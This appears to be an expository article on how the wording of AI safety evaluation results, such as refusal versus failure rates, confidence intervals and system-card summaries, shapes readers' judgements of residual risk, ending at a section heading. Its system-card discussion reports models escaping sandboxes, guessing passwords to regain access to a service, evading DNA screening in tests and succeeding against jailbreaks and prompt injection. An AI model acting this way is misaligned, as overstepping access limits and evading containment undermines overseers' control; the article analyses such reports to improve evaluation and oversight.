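# How the framing of AI safety evaluation results affects readers' judgements of residual risk

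## Safety evaluation results, residual risk and framing

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves harmfully or could help someone cause harm. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests before and sometimes after a model's release. The developer usually reports the results in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards and the developer's conclusions about risk. Most people who act on a system card never saw the tests, so the wording of the results could matter a good deal. A developer can write that the model refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, or that it answered 20 of them. It can report the 20 answers on the first page or in an appendix. Framing means choosing among true descriptions in this way, and it may change how much risk readers think remains. Most experiments on this question have been in other fields, including medicine.

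### What an evaluation measures and who acts on it

In a typical misuse test, evaluators write a set of harmful requests, send each one to the model one or more times, and grade every answer. The grader may be a human expert, a program that looks for stock refusal phrases, or a second language model with written instructions. Evaluators can report the share of requests the model declines, called the refusal rate, or the share of answers that are harmful, called the harmful-response rate. When the requests are adversarial, meaning worded to get past the model's safeguards, the harmful-response rate is called the attack success rate. Other evaluations measure what a model can do, or what it tends to do when acting on its own, but many of these also produce a count of successes and failures.

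A safety evaluation's result depends on the grader as well as the model being tested. In its guide *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, warns that a language model acting as judge can systematically misclassify refusals, which biases the result in one direction. The Network asks evaluators to disclose how far humans checked the automated grades.

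Several kinds of reader then use the result to make different decisions. A release committee inside the company decides whether to ship the model, hold it back or add safeguards first. Commitment 4 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes this a formal step by having signatories specify in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept and use that to decide whether to go ahead with development, release or use. A regulator decides whether the developer has met its legal duties and whether to demand more. Auditors check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Legislators seldom care about a single model, but they use such documents to judge whether the current rules are enough. A customer decides whether to buy the model, which tasks to use it for and what controls of its own to add. The committee can usually go back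 to the test transcripts, while the legislator and the customer mostly have only the developer's wording.

### Residual risk

All of these readers want to know what risk is left. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines residual risk in the usual way, as the risk that remains after risk reduction measures are in place. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The probability includes how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event then happens, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm. The US standards institute NIST has a glossary entry, *residual risk*, that collects much the same definitions from security documents.

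The definition doesn't specify whose protective measures count. Electropedia (2013), an online vocabulary of electrotechnical terms, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has added all of theirs. A system card describes something close to the designer's residual risk. The residual risk is different for a bank that puts its own filter in front of the model, or for a start-up that connects the model to laboratory software. According to a note in ISO's risk vocabulary, quoted in BCMpedia's *Residual Risk*, residual risk can also include risk that nobody has identified. This matters for AI systems because evaluators can only test for the misuse they have thought of.

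European law also uses the term "residual risk". Under Article 9 of the AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page), the provider of a high-risk AI system must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk can both be judged acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand. The article covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, but not every general-purpose model that has a system card. For the systems it covers, somebody is expected to read the test results and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

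In the ISO/IEC scheme, the 20 harmful answers in the test bear only on the chance that the hazardous event happens once a harmful request arrives. They don't measure exposure, which depends on how often such requests arrive. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and one in 100,000 resembles the test requests, it receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and, at a rate of 2%, gives about 20 harmful answers. If one request in 1,000 resembles them, the same model gives about 2,000 harmful answers a day, although the sentence in the system card would be identical.

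### What 20 in 1,000 can support

Take the example in its cleanest form. Evaluators sent 1,000 separate requests once each, and every answer was either a refusal or a harmful answer. The harmful-response rate is 2%. But the 1,000 requests are a sample of the requests that people might send, and another 1,000 of the same kind could easily have produced 14 harmful answers or 27. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of requests and z = 1.96, the Wilson score formula, which behaves well for rates close to 0 or 1, is

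(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. We would therefore expect about 20,000 harmful answers in a million comparable requests, though the test result is compatible with anything from 13,000 to 31,000. These figures all describe the same evidence, but few readers would find "2%" and "20,000" equally alarming at first sight.

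Smaller tests leave much wider ranges. In an example from the AAIMES Network, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. Evaluators often leave such ranges out. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the time the results came without any estimate of variability. Hiring is very different from weapons or cyberattacks, so the figure is at most weak evidence about safety reports in general.

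A result of no failures at all is the easiest to over-read. Let p be the true failure rate and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance that one trial passes without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. How large could p be before a clean run became surprising? If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit lies where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 300 independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 1% (more precisely, 0.994%), or 10,000 failures per million. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.5% would do so about 22% of the time. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take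 about three million trials without a failure.

The rule means that comparing reports by their wording can mislead. "5 failures in 1,000" gives slightly more assurance against a high failure rate than "No failures in 300", although it sounds worse. By the score formula above, the upper end of the interval is about 1.2% for the larger test and about 1.3% for the smaller one.

### What a failure rate leaves out

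Severity is one of the two parts of the ISO/IEC definition of risk. Twenty harmful answers might be twenty insults, or nineteen insults and one usable plan for an attack. A reader who learns only the rate of harmful answers has to guess how severe they were, and two readers may guess very differently.

The interval of 1.3% to 3.1% also holds only for requests similar in subject, language and style to those in the test set. Wilson, Kang and colleagues borrow a distinction from risk science between two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from random variation among similar cases, and a confidence interval describes it. The other comes from not knowing enough about the system or the world, and running ten thousand more requests of the same kind will not remove it. They recommend that assessors qualify a probability by rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Readers could then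 at least see a difference between a 2% rate on a test set that resembles real misuse and a 2% rate on a hastily assembled one.

Coverage also includes the form in which people use the model. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each, to four OpenAI models, both alone and inside software that turns a model into a scientific agent with tools and instructions. GPT-5.2 alone gave at least one harmful answer in three tries to 2% of the requests. Inside an agent called Biomni, the share was 24%, although the model was unchanged and the requests were not disguised. The share stayed level or fell in some other combinations of model and agent, but a result for a model alone is still weak evidence about the products that people build on it.

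The formulas also assume independent trials, but test requests often aren't independent. If the 1,000 requests are really 200 requests in five wordings each, and the model always treats the five wordings alike, then the 20 harmful answers amount to four failures in 200, and the interval widens to between 0.8% and 5.0%. This is the extreme case, but milder forms appear in published results. Lee and colleagues report a harmful-success rate of 2.7% for GPT-6-Luna on undisguised requests. They ran 50 requests three times each and got 4 harmful answers out of 150, all from the same two requests. Their standard error of 0.7 points measures variation between the three runs and, as they say, leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of requests. Treated as 2 failures in 50, the same data give an interval from about 1% to more than 13%.

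A similar problem affects the clean results in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how 19 models respond to requests about protein design. As a check, *RefusalBench* includes 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, each sent to every model five times. Seven models refused all 75, and the paper gives an interval of 95.1% to 100% for their refusal rate, which means a failure rate of at most 4.9%. But if a model's five responses to the same request always agree, 75 trials hold no more information than 15, and by the exact form of the rule of three the failure rate could be as high as 18%. The right upper limit presumably lies between 4.9% and 18%, but readers can't tell where from "75 out of 75".

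Attackers adapt, so a test with a fixed list of requests can miss attacks that would work. Lee and colleagues found that an adaptive attack on GPT-5.5 worked on 2% of requests against the bare model, but on 38% to 60% when the model ran inside the five agents.

### Equivalent frames and emphasis

Two descriptions are equivalent frames when each implies the other. "The model refused 980 of 1,000 requests" and "the model gave harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 requests" are equivalent if every response was either a refusal or a harmful answer, because readers can then work out one number by subtracting the other from the total. Descriptions of a change over time can also be equivalent if they include the starting point. If the next version of the model refuses 990, the developer can report a rise in refusals from 98% to 99% or a fall in harmful answers from 2% to 1%. The rise looks tiny, although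 harmful answers have halved. "We halved harmful answers" alone is not equivalent to either description, because it would also be true of a drop from 40% to 20%.

In emphasis framing, the writer puts some true facts first or gives them more room than others, so two accurate summaries can contain different information. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 requests, and 15 of those answers are among the 100 requests about one dangerous subject. The rate is 15% on that subject and about 0.6% on everything else. One summary gives the overall rate of 2% and leaves the breakdown to an appendix, while another opens with the 15%. Readers cannot derive the 15% from the 2%, so a committee that reads only the summary gets different facts depending on which one the developer wrote.

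This matters for what an experiment can prove. If readers of the two summaries disagree about the risk, they may be responding sensibly to different evidence, in which case the problem is the summary. If readers of two equivalent frames disagree, the wording caused the difference, because the evidence was the same. Even then, the readers may not be irrational, because writers do not choose their frames at random and a reader can learn something from the choice. For example, a developer whose earlier system cards all gave refusals, and which now writes "20 harmful answers", may be signalling that 20 was more than it expected. Information leakage is what a reader can validly infer from the writer's choice between equivalent frames. Because of it, the 980 and 20 figures can convey different information even though they are arithmetically equivalent.

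### Refusals and failures are often not complements

The simple example assumes that a model either refuses a harmful request or gives a harmful answer. Real evaluations often include other responses, such as misunderstanding the request, changing the subject, answering a milder question, or trying to help but getting the chemistry wrong. When these are common, the refusal rate and the harmful-response rate don't add up to 100%, so neither can substitute for the other.

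Lee and colleagues used a keyword search to count explicit refusals and a panel of three automated judges to decide which answers were harmful. The table shows their averages for undisguised requests to the four models without any agent software. The last column, calculated from those averages, gives the smallest possible share of responses that were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

| Model | Explicit refusal | Harmful answer | Neither (at least) |
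|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.3% | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 46.0% | 2.7% | 51.3% |

For GPT-5.2, the refusal rate and the harmful-answer rate happen to add up to roughly 100%. For GPT-6-Luna, more than half of the responses are neither refusals nor harmful answers. A reader who sees only refusal rates would conclude that GPT-6-Luna is far more dangerous than GPT-5.6-Luna, because refusals drop from 89.3% to 46.0%. A reader who sees only harmful-answer rates would conclude that it is somewhat safer, because those drop from 6.0% to 2.7%, although this difference is only five answers out of 150 and so is weak evidence. An experimenter who showed "46% refused" to one group of readers and "2.7% harmful" to another would therefore be testing the effect of different information, not different framings of the same fact.

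Of the two rates, the harmful-response rate is closer to the definition of residual risk, because a response that neither refuses nor gives usable help harms nobody. But how well it indicates future risk depends on why the other responses were harmless. Lee and colleagues do not know what the unclassified responses contained. They suggest that a response can count as neither a refusal nor harmful if it is incomplete or technically unsuccessful, and they doubt that technical errors will keep preventing harm as models improve. The low rate may last if GPT-6-Luna declined in words that the keyword search missed, but if it tried to comply and failed, a more capable successor with the same tendencies could do much more harm. This is a reason to report both rates and to read some of the responses that count as neither.

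In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and colleagues measured that middle ground by sorting responses into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. On requests about pathogens and toxins with both legitimate and dangerous uses, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused directly in 6.4% of cases, complied fully in 16.2% and complied partially, with caveats and omissions, in 64.3%. A count with only two categories would have to classify these partial answers as either compliance or refusal. Because the requests had a plausible research purpose, partial help is not necessarily harmful, but it is not a refusal either.

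Even the meaning of "refusal" can change within a single paper. Weidener and colleagues count direct refusals and non-responses toward the headline rate in their methods section, but direct and indirect refusals in their results. For the same GPT-5.4 Mini responses to one group of requests, the first rule gives a refusal rate of 31.0% and the second gives 42.1%. A reader who saw "refused 31%" in one summary and "refused 42%" in another would think they described two different models.

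A refusal rate can also rise without any gain in safety. When Weidener and colleagues asked for the same kinds of design work on harmless human proteins, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the time, against 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Both versions refused every request in the riskiest group. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, mostly because Opus 4.7 refused more harmless work. The researchers all work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and treat refusals largely as an obstacle to biology, which may influence their claim that models are misranked. Their ranking rewards models for distinguishing harmless requests from risky ones. Kimi K2.6 ranks low because it refuses nearly everything, yet it refused 95.3% of the riskiest requests, compared with 81.7% for the top-ranked model, Grok 4.20. Someone who cares only about residual risk could reasonably prefer Kimi, but someone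 running a laboratory would not.

### When a judgement is too high or too low

Claiming that a framing misleads readers requires a standard to compare their judgements with, which is fairly easy to set for questions about frequency. If readers are told about the 20 harmful answers and asked how many to expect in a million comparable requests, the best answer is about 20,000, and the evidence supports 13,000 to 31,000. On that evidence, 2,000 is too low and 200,000 is too high. The standard applies only to what readers conclude from the stated results, because someone with outside knowledge, such as that the developer's earlier tests turned out to be too easy, may have good reason to answer above the range.

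Questions about overall risk are harder because nobody knows the true value, which depends partly on severity, exposure and misuses that no one has tested. Researchers can still test whether judgements are consistent by randomly assigning readers to one of two equivalent frames and asking them all how much risk remains. People differ in how risky a thing seems to them, and Wilson, Kang and colleagues mention familiarity and a feeling of control as reasons. Random assignment spreads those differences evenly across the groups. If the average judgements still differ by more than chance would explain, the choice of frame affected them, whether through the words themselves or through what readers inferred from the writer's choice. The comparison cannot show which group was more accurate.

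To find out whether a framing makes readers' judgements of risk too low or too high, an experimenter needs a reference group of similar readers who get both counts, the interval, the severity of the 20 answers and a description of the test set, with time to study them. Judgements below the reference group's can then be treated as too low, and judgements above it as too high. The same comparison works for emphasis framing, where disagreement between readers of the two versions proves little because the versions differ in content. The reference group's judgement is only a stand-in for the truth, since well-informed readers can all be wrong, most obviously about risks that the tests didn't cover.

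Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on values as well as facts, so judgements of it mostly cannot be called too high or too low. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A legislator who finds 2% intolerable and a customer who finds it acceptable may agree on every fact. But a reader's values do not change between "980 refused" and "20 answered", so if approval changes with the wording, something other than values is affecting it. A threshold fixed in advance, of the kind that Article 9 calls for, leaves less room for this. If the developer has committed to a rate of at most 1%, then 20 harmful answers in 1,000 exceed that limit, since even the lower end of the interval is above it, and a reader who concludes from "refused 980 of 1,000" that the model passed is mistaken.

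## How recent system cards word refusals and failures

Recent system cards usually report the share of responses that a grader found acceptable, whether or not the model refused. They seldom give a simple count such as "the model refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) uses a "safe completion rate", the share of test conversations in which nothing the model wrote or did breaks OpenAI's safety policies. An older OpenAI evaluations page calls a similar measure "not_unsafe". Anthropic uses a "harmless response rate", which it put at 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1.

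### Counting successes or failures

These measures all count successes, and they are easier to convert into failure rates than a refusal rate is, because each response either passes or fails. In its post on the path to Astra, OpenAI instead reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's training to refuse.) How to interpret the other 8.5% depends on what "refuses" means. In the system card's jailbreak test, OpenAI counts the attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe assistance. If the post uses the word in the same way, Astra gave unsafe assistance in all of the remaining 8.5%. If the word means an explicit refusal, some of the 8.5% may have been harmless answers, like the unclassified responses in the chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues.

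When a model does something wrong on its own initiative, developers mostly report how often it happens. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 would break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The model used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model tried to get round restrictions or into a service it had no right to use. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

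The choice of frame seems to depend on the risk being tested. Companies tend to count successes when they test whether a model resists attack or misuse, and failures when they test whether it misbehaves unprompted. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's report that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 on election integrity. The pattern may be only a convention, but a reader who wants to compare misuse risk with misalignment risk has to convert one of the figures first.

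### Real figures in the opposite frame

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. OpenAI reports that its "defender success rate" against these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If the grader gives no partial marks, this means the attacker's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

The defender's success rate rose by 3.56 percentage points, while successful attacks fell by 94%, from 377 in 10,000 to 21. The failure frame therefore shows the larger relative improvement, but it also mentions the attacks that still succeed. When a result gets worse, the failure frame makes the decline look larger, to the developer's disadvantage. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84%, 1.4 points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate therefore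 nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to about 2.2%.

Restating a success rate as a failure rate also makes the margin of error larger relative to the result. Opus 4.1's success rate of 98.76% becomes a failure rate of 1.24%, with a range from 0.95% to 1.53%. The margin of 0.29 percentage points is a tiny fraction of the success rate but almost a quarter of the failure rate. About 5,600 independent responses would give this margin at 95% confidence. Reporting a result to two decimal places does not show that it is this precise. Even with 10,000 independent attacks, the margin on OpenAI's 0.21% would be about 0.09 points, so the second decimal place would mean very little.

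For capabilities that attackers could use, a higher score can mean more danger. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, and calls this a 10.2% relative increase. The same improvement is also a 44% drop in the share of vulnerabilities missed, from 18.7% to 10.4%.

A rate's meaning also depends on whether it counts single attempts or series of attempts. For jailbreaks that run over several turns, OpenAI reports a worst-case figure, in which the model succeeds at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n. If attempts were independent and the model withstood each with probability d, this figure would be dⁿ. With d = 0.9979, taken from the prompt injection result purely for illustration, the model would withstand 100 attempts in a row about 81% of the time and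 1,000 attempts about 12% of the time. A rate of 99.79% could therefore describe a model that a persistent attacker usually beats. Real attempts are not independent, and the worst-case figure would be higher if some targets nearly always hold and others nearly always fail, and lower if the attacker learns from each failure.

### What went into the test

Readers can't learn from either frame how hard the test was. OpenAI built its main set of harmful requests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models, and it says that their lower refusal rates were therefore expected. The comparison therefore somewhat favours Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training,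 which helps to show that Astra did not simply learn the test but does not remove this advantage. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for these results, but they cover only sampling error.

The cards also differ in what they test. OpenAI ran its harmful-request and jailbreak evaluations on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards used in production. By default, Anthropic tested the final Opus 5 model with safeguards included. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, it chose which version to use for each test. OpenAI's safe completion rates therefore can't be ranked against Anthropic's harmless response rates, and a result for the model alone doesn't measure residual risk.

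Anthropic's sandbox test errs towards being too hard. It used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 escaped in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and the fall to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 escaped in 3.3%, which is only about four scenarios more than Mythos 5.2 and too small a difference to be meaningful. But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

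### Summaries without the numbers

Anthropic leaves the rates for harmful requests out of the executive summary, so the wording can vary most there. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 kept "high harmless response rates" on single harmful requests and had among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reported that the model gave "undesirable responses" to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described its harmless response rate as "slightly lower" than that of Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances.

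The frame went from successes to failures and back to successes within two months. Anthropic used the failure frame when the result had got worse, which suggests that it does not always pick the kinder wording. On both September dates, however, it reported the good news, that the model rarely over-refused benign requests, before the results on harmful ones. The phrase "somewhat more often" could describe a rise from 1% to 1.3% or from 1% to 2%. The results begin on page 52 of the Opus 5 card and page 60 of the card for the 5.1 models.

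Anthropic describes some failures as well as counting them. In the body of the Opus 5 card, it describes how an early version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. In the summary, it mentions only "rarer cases of attempting to access a service illegitimately", gives a figure of fewer than 0.01%, and explains that the model was trying to finish the user's task. In a million outputs, 0.01% would be 100.

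OpenAI's seven-point summary begins with the most serious finding, that Astra reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability. This means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The fifth point is that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Most of the other headings compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, using phrases such as "significantly more robust" and "better aligned". These comparisons don't show how much risk remains, and "Critical" rates only what the model can do. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anyone who read only the first version missed this clarification, which is also the point behind the rule of three.

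A result can change further when other outlets report it. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports 55% fewer blocks "on legitimate requests". That would be an improvement, but a fall in all blocks might mean that some harmful requests now get through. Neither report gives the number of blocks before or after.

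### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 rates overall alignment risk as "very low", and its card for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Alignment risk here is roughly the risk that a model causes serious harm while pursuing something its developers did not intend. The table lists these ratings alongside two earlier ones, from Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and its Opus 4.8 card, and the latest one, as Help Net Security reports it.

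| 2026 | Model | Risk that Anthropic rated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Sabotage by the model | Very low but not negligible |
| May | Opus 4.8 | Several catastrophic risks together | Low, given current mitigations |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Significantly harmful outcomes enabled by misaligned actions | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Low rather than very low |
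| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Low |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations | Low |

Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low" before Opus 5.5, in its August *Risk Report* (2026), the kind of document in which it makes such judgements in full. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. On Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic rated the 5.1 models "low", after rating Fable 5, the general-release sibling of Mythos 5, "very low". It had become less sure of its earlier judgement, and because its policy is for each Risk Report to cover all of its models at the time, the doubt presumably applies to Opus 5 too. The two Opus cards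 therefore don't show that Opus 5.5 is the riskier model.

Anthropic gives a reason for the step from "very low" to "low", but the summaries of the September cards do not give a probability or number of incidents at which the label changes. The section on alignment risk in the Opus 5 card also gives no probability for "very low". In its July verdict, Anthropic judged the risk higher than for models before Mythos Preview but still called it "very low".

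It is less clear whether the two ratings cover the same thing. Read literally, the September rating covers only catastrophes, which are a subset of the "significantly harmful outcomes" rated in July, and gives them a higher risk. The risk for the broader July class would then have risen at least as much. But Anthropic may well use the two phrases interchangeably. Elsewhere in the July card, it describes the same threat as misaligned actions that raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. I think the subject stayed roughly the same and the confidence dropped, though the wording does not settle it.

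Both September cards refer readers to the August Risk Report, where Anthropic expresses its argument in degrees of likelihood. One of the report's main claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Of the four supporting claims, two use "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion may be justified, because several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are reasonably independent. The strength of the combined case depends on how much the reasons overlap, and readers can't calculate it from the wording alone.

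Some outside readers want firmer risk thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November card, thezvi calls such marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes", although he tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low. His clearest example is a biological weapons exercise in which graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the next threshold, and he asks how much higher the estimate would have had to be. No submission in the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is a fair reason for Anthropic's judgement but doesn't establish where the threshold is.

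Anthropic does define such labels in at least one case. A test in the Opus 5 card measures whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by DNA synthesis companies. The model reaches the "low concern" threshold if it evades at least one screening method for all 10 target pathogens, and the "high concern" threshold if it evades every method for at least one pathogen. Opus 5 evaded at least one method for 7 of the 10, so it "does not meet the low-concern threshold". Out of context, that phrase could mean that the concern is greater than low, but here it means that the concern is less. The definition lets readers check the verdict against the result.

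### Reporting standards and the law

Reporting standards mostly deal with what a developer discloses. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations, covers how the developer built and graded the test, how it ran the model, how uncertain the results are and how they support the conclusion. A developer could meet these requirements whether it reported a success rate or a failure rate. A verdict of "low" with no explanation would not meet the requirement to connect results to conclusions, but that requirement does not define "low".

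Anthropic says that its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An accurate refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests would probably fall outside this rule, because the act limits "catastrophic" to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A developer would be at much greater legal risk if it described the risk of such an event as "very low" after its own staff had concluded that it was substantial.

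The EU code requires signatories to report to the AI Office on a model's systemic risks and to justify their decision that those risks are acceptable. These requirements cover the substance of the developer's case, but the developer can choose whether to report 980 refusals or 20 failures. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, but a public system card is not such a reply.

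## Accuracy rate or error rate: experiments with AI performance figures

Several experiments told people how well an AI system performed, either as an accuracy rate or as an error rate, and then measured what they thought of the system or whether they followed its advice. These are the closest experiments to a developer's choice between reporting refusals and reporting failures. Psychologists call this attribute framing: describing one property of a thing in positive or negative terms, as when a shop labels the same meat "75% lean" or "25% fat". The systems in these experiments diagnose diseases, screen job applicants or drive cars. None is a language model that answers or refuses harmful requests, so the results apply to safety reports only by analogy.

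### Choosing a system to deploy

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to act as deployers, the people or organisations that put an AI system to use. A deployer is in roughly the same position as a customer who reads a system card. Each participant read about one of four uses: diagnosing an eye disease from images, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers will repay, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. They then chose one of three systems, of which the more accurate were less transparent.

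| System | Accuracy frame | Error frame | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | Full |
| B | 85% | 15% | Partial |
| C | 95% | 5% | None |

Each participant saw either accuracy rates or error rates, assigned at random. Each percentage came with a matching frequency, such as 85 correct predictions in 100 cases. The instructions presented all three systems as already in use elsewhere. After choosing a system, participants rated it on five-point scales. Six items measured its perceived competence (for example, "I am confident in the capabilities of the system") and two measured trust.

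People who saw accuracy rates gave higher ratings for both competence and trust. Hunsicker and colleagues report the differences as regression coefficients (b), which, with only two frames, equal the gaps between the groups in scale points. The gap was 0.17 for competence, after adjusting for which system people had chosen, and 0.18 for trust. The average trust rating was 3.72, so the accuracy group must have averaged about 3.8 and the error group about 3.6. The frame accounted for about 1% of the variation in trust ratings (R² = 0.01). The 95% interval for the trust gap, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 0.04 to 0.32 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

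The change of wording shifted competence ratings by 0.17 points, about the same as the difference associated with ten percentage points of accuracy at the lower end of the accuracy range. People who chose system B rated its competence 0.17 points higher than people who chose system A rated theirs, and B makes ten more correct predictions in every hundred cases. Ratings differed by 0.51 points between B and C, which is another ten percentage points more accurate. The comparison is rough because participants picked their own systems and the systems also differed in transparency.

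The researchers excluded 50 people who failed a check on which use or which frame they had seen. That is reasonable for an experiment about wording, but the estimates therefore describe readers who noticed the frame and remembered it a few minutes later. The effect may be smaller for someone who skims a long document.

#### Why the choice of system hardly moved

The frame had no detectable effect on which system people chose. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected error rates to push people towards system C by drawing attention to possible losses. The size of the relative changes also gave reason to expect this, since accuracy rises by about 27% between A and C, but errors fall by 80%. OpenAI's prompt injection figures show the same asymmetry.

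The choices leaned in the expected direction. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 19% lower for people who saw accuracy rates than for people who saw error rates (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.58 to 1.14). But the interval includes 1, so the result is also consistent with no difference.

According to the fitted model, among participants who chose a medical system and did not have to justify their choice, about 41% would pick system C after reading error rates and about 36% after reading accuracy rates. Across the interval around the estimated effect, the 36% could be anything from 29% to 44%. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect on choice, but not a drop of 12 percentage points, which would matter a good deal to a company selling system C.

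The study's design could also explain why impressions changed while choices did not. Each participant saw all three systems in the same frame, so if error rates make every system look slightly less competent, participants can still rank the three in the same order and choose the same one. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest instead that people who read about errors may conclude that mistakes will happen whatever they pick, and so care less about picking the most accurate system. Under either explanation, the result doesn't easily carry over to a release committee, which usually has to approve or reject a single model. It also doesn't cover a customer who compares one developer's success rate with another's failure rate.

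Committee members also have to defend their decisions. The experiment simulated this by telling some participants that they alone were responsible for their choice and must be able to justify it. These participants leaned towards accuracy (odds ratio 1.45), but the effect appeared or disappeared depending on whether the analysis included the 106 people who had failed the check on this instruction. Hunsicker and colleagues sensibly decline to interpret it.

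The field in which the system was used made a clearer difference than the framing. The odds of favouring accuracy were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring.

### Following wrong advice

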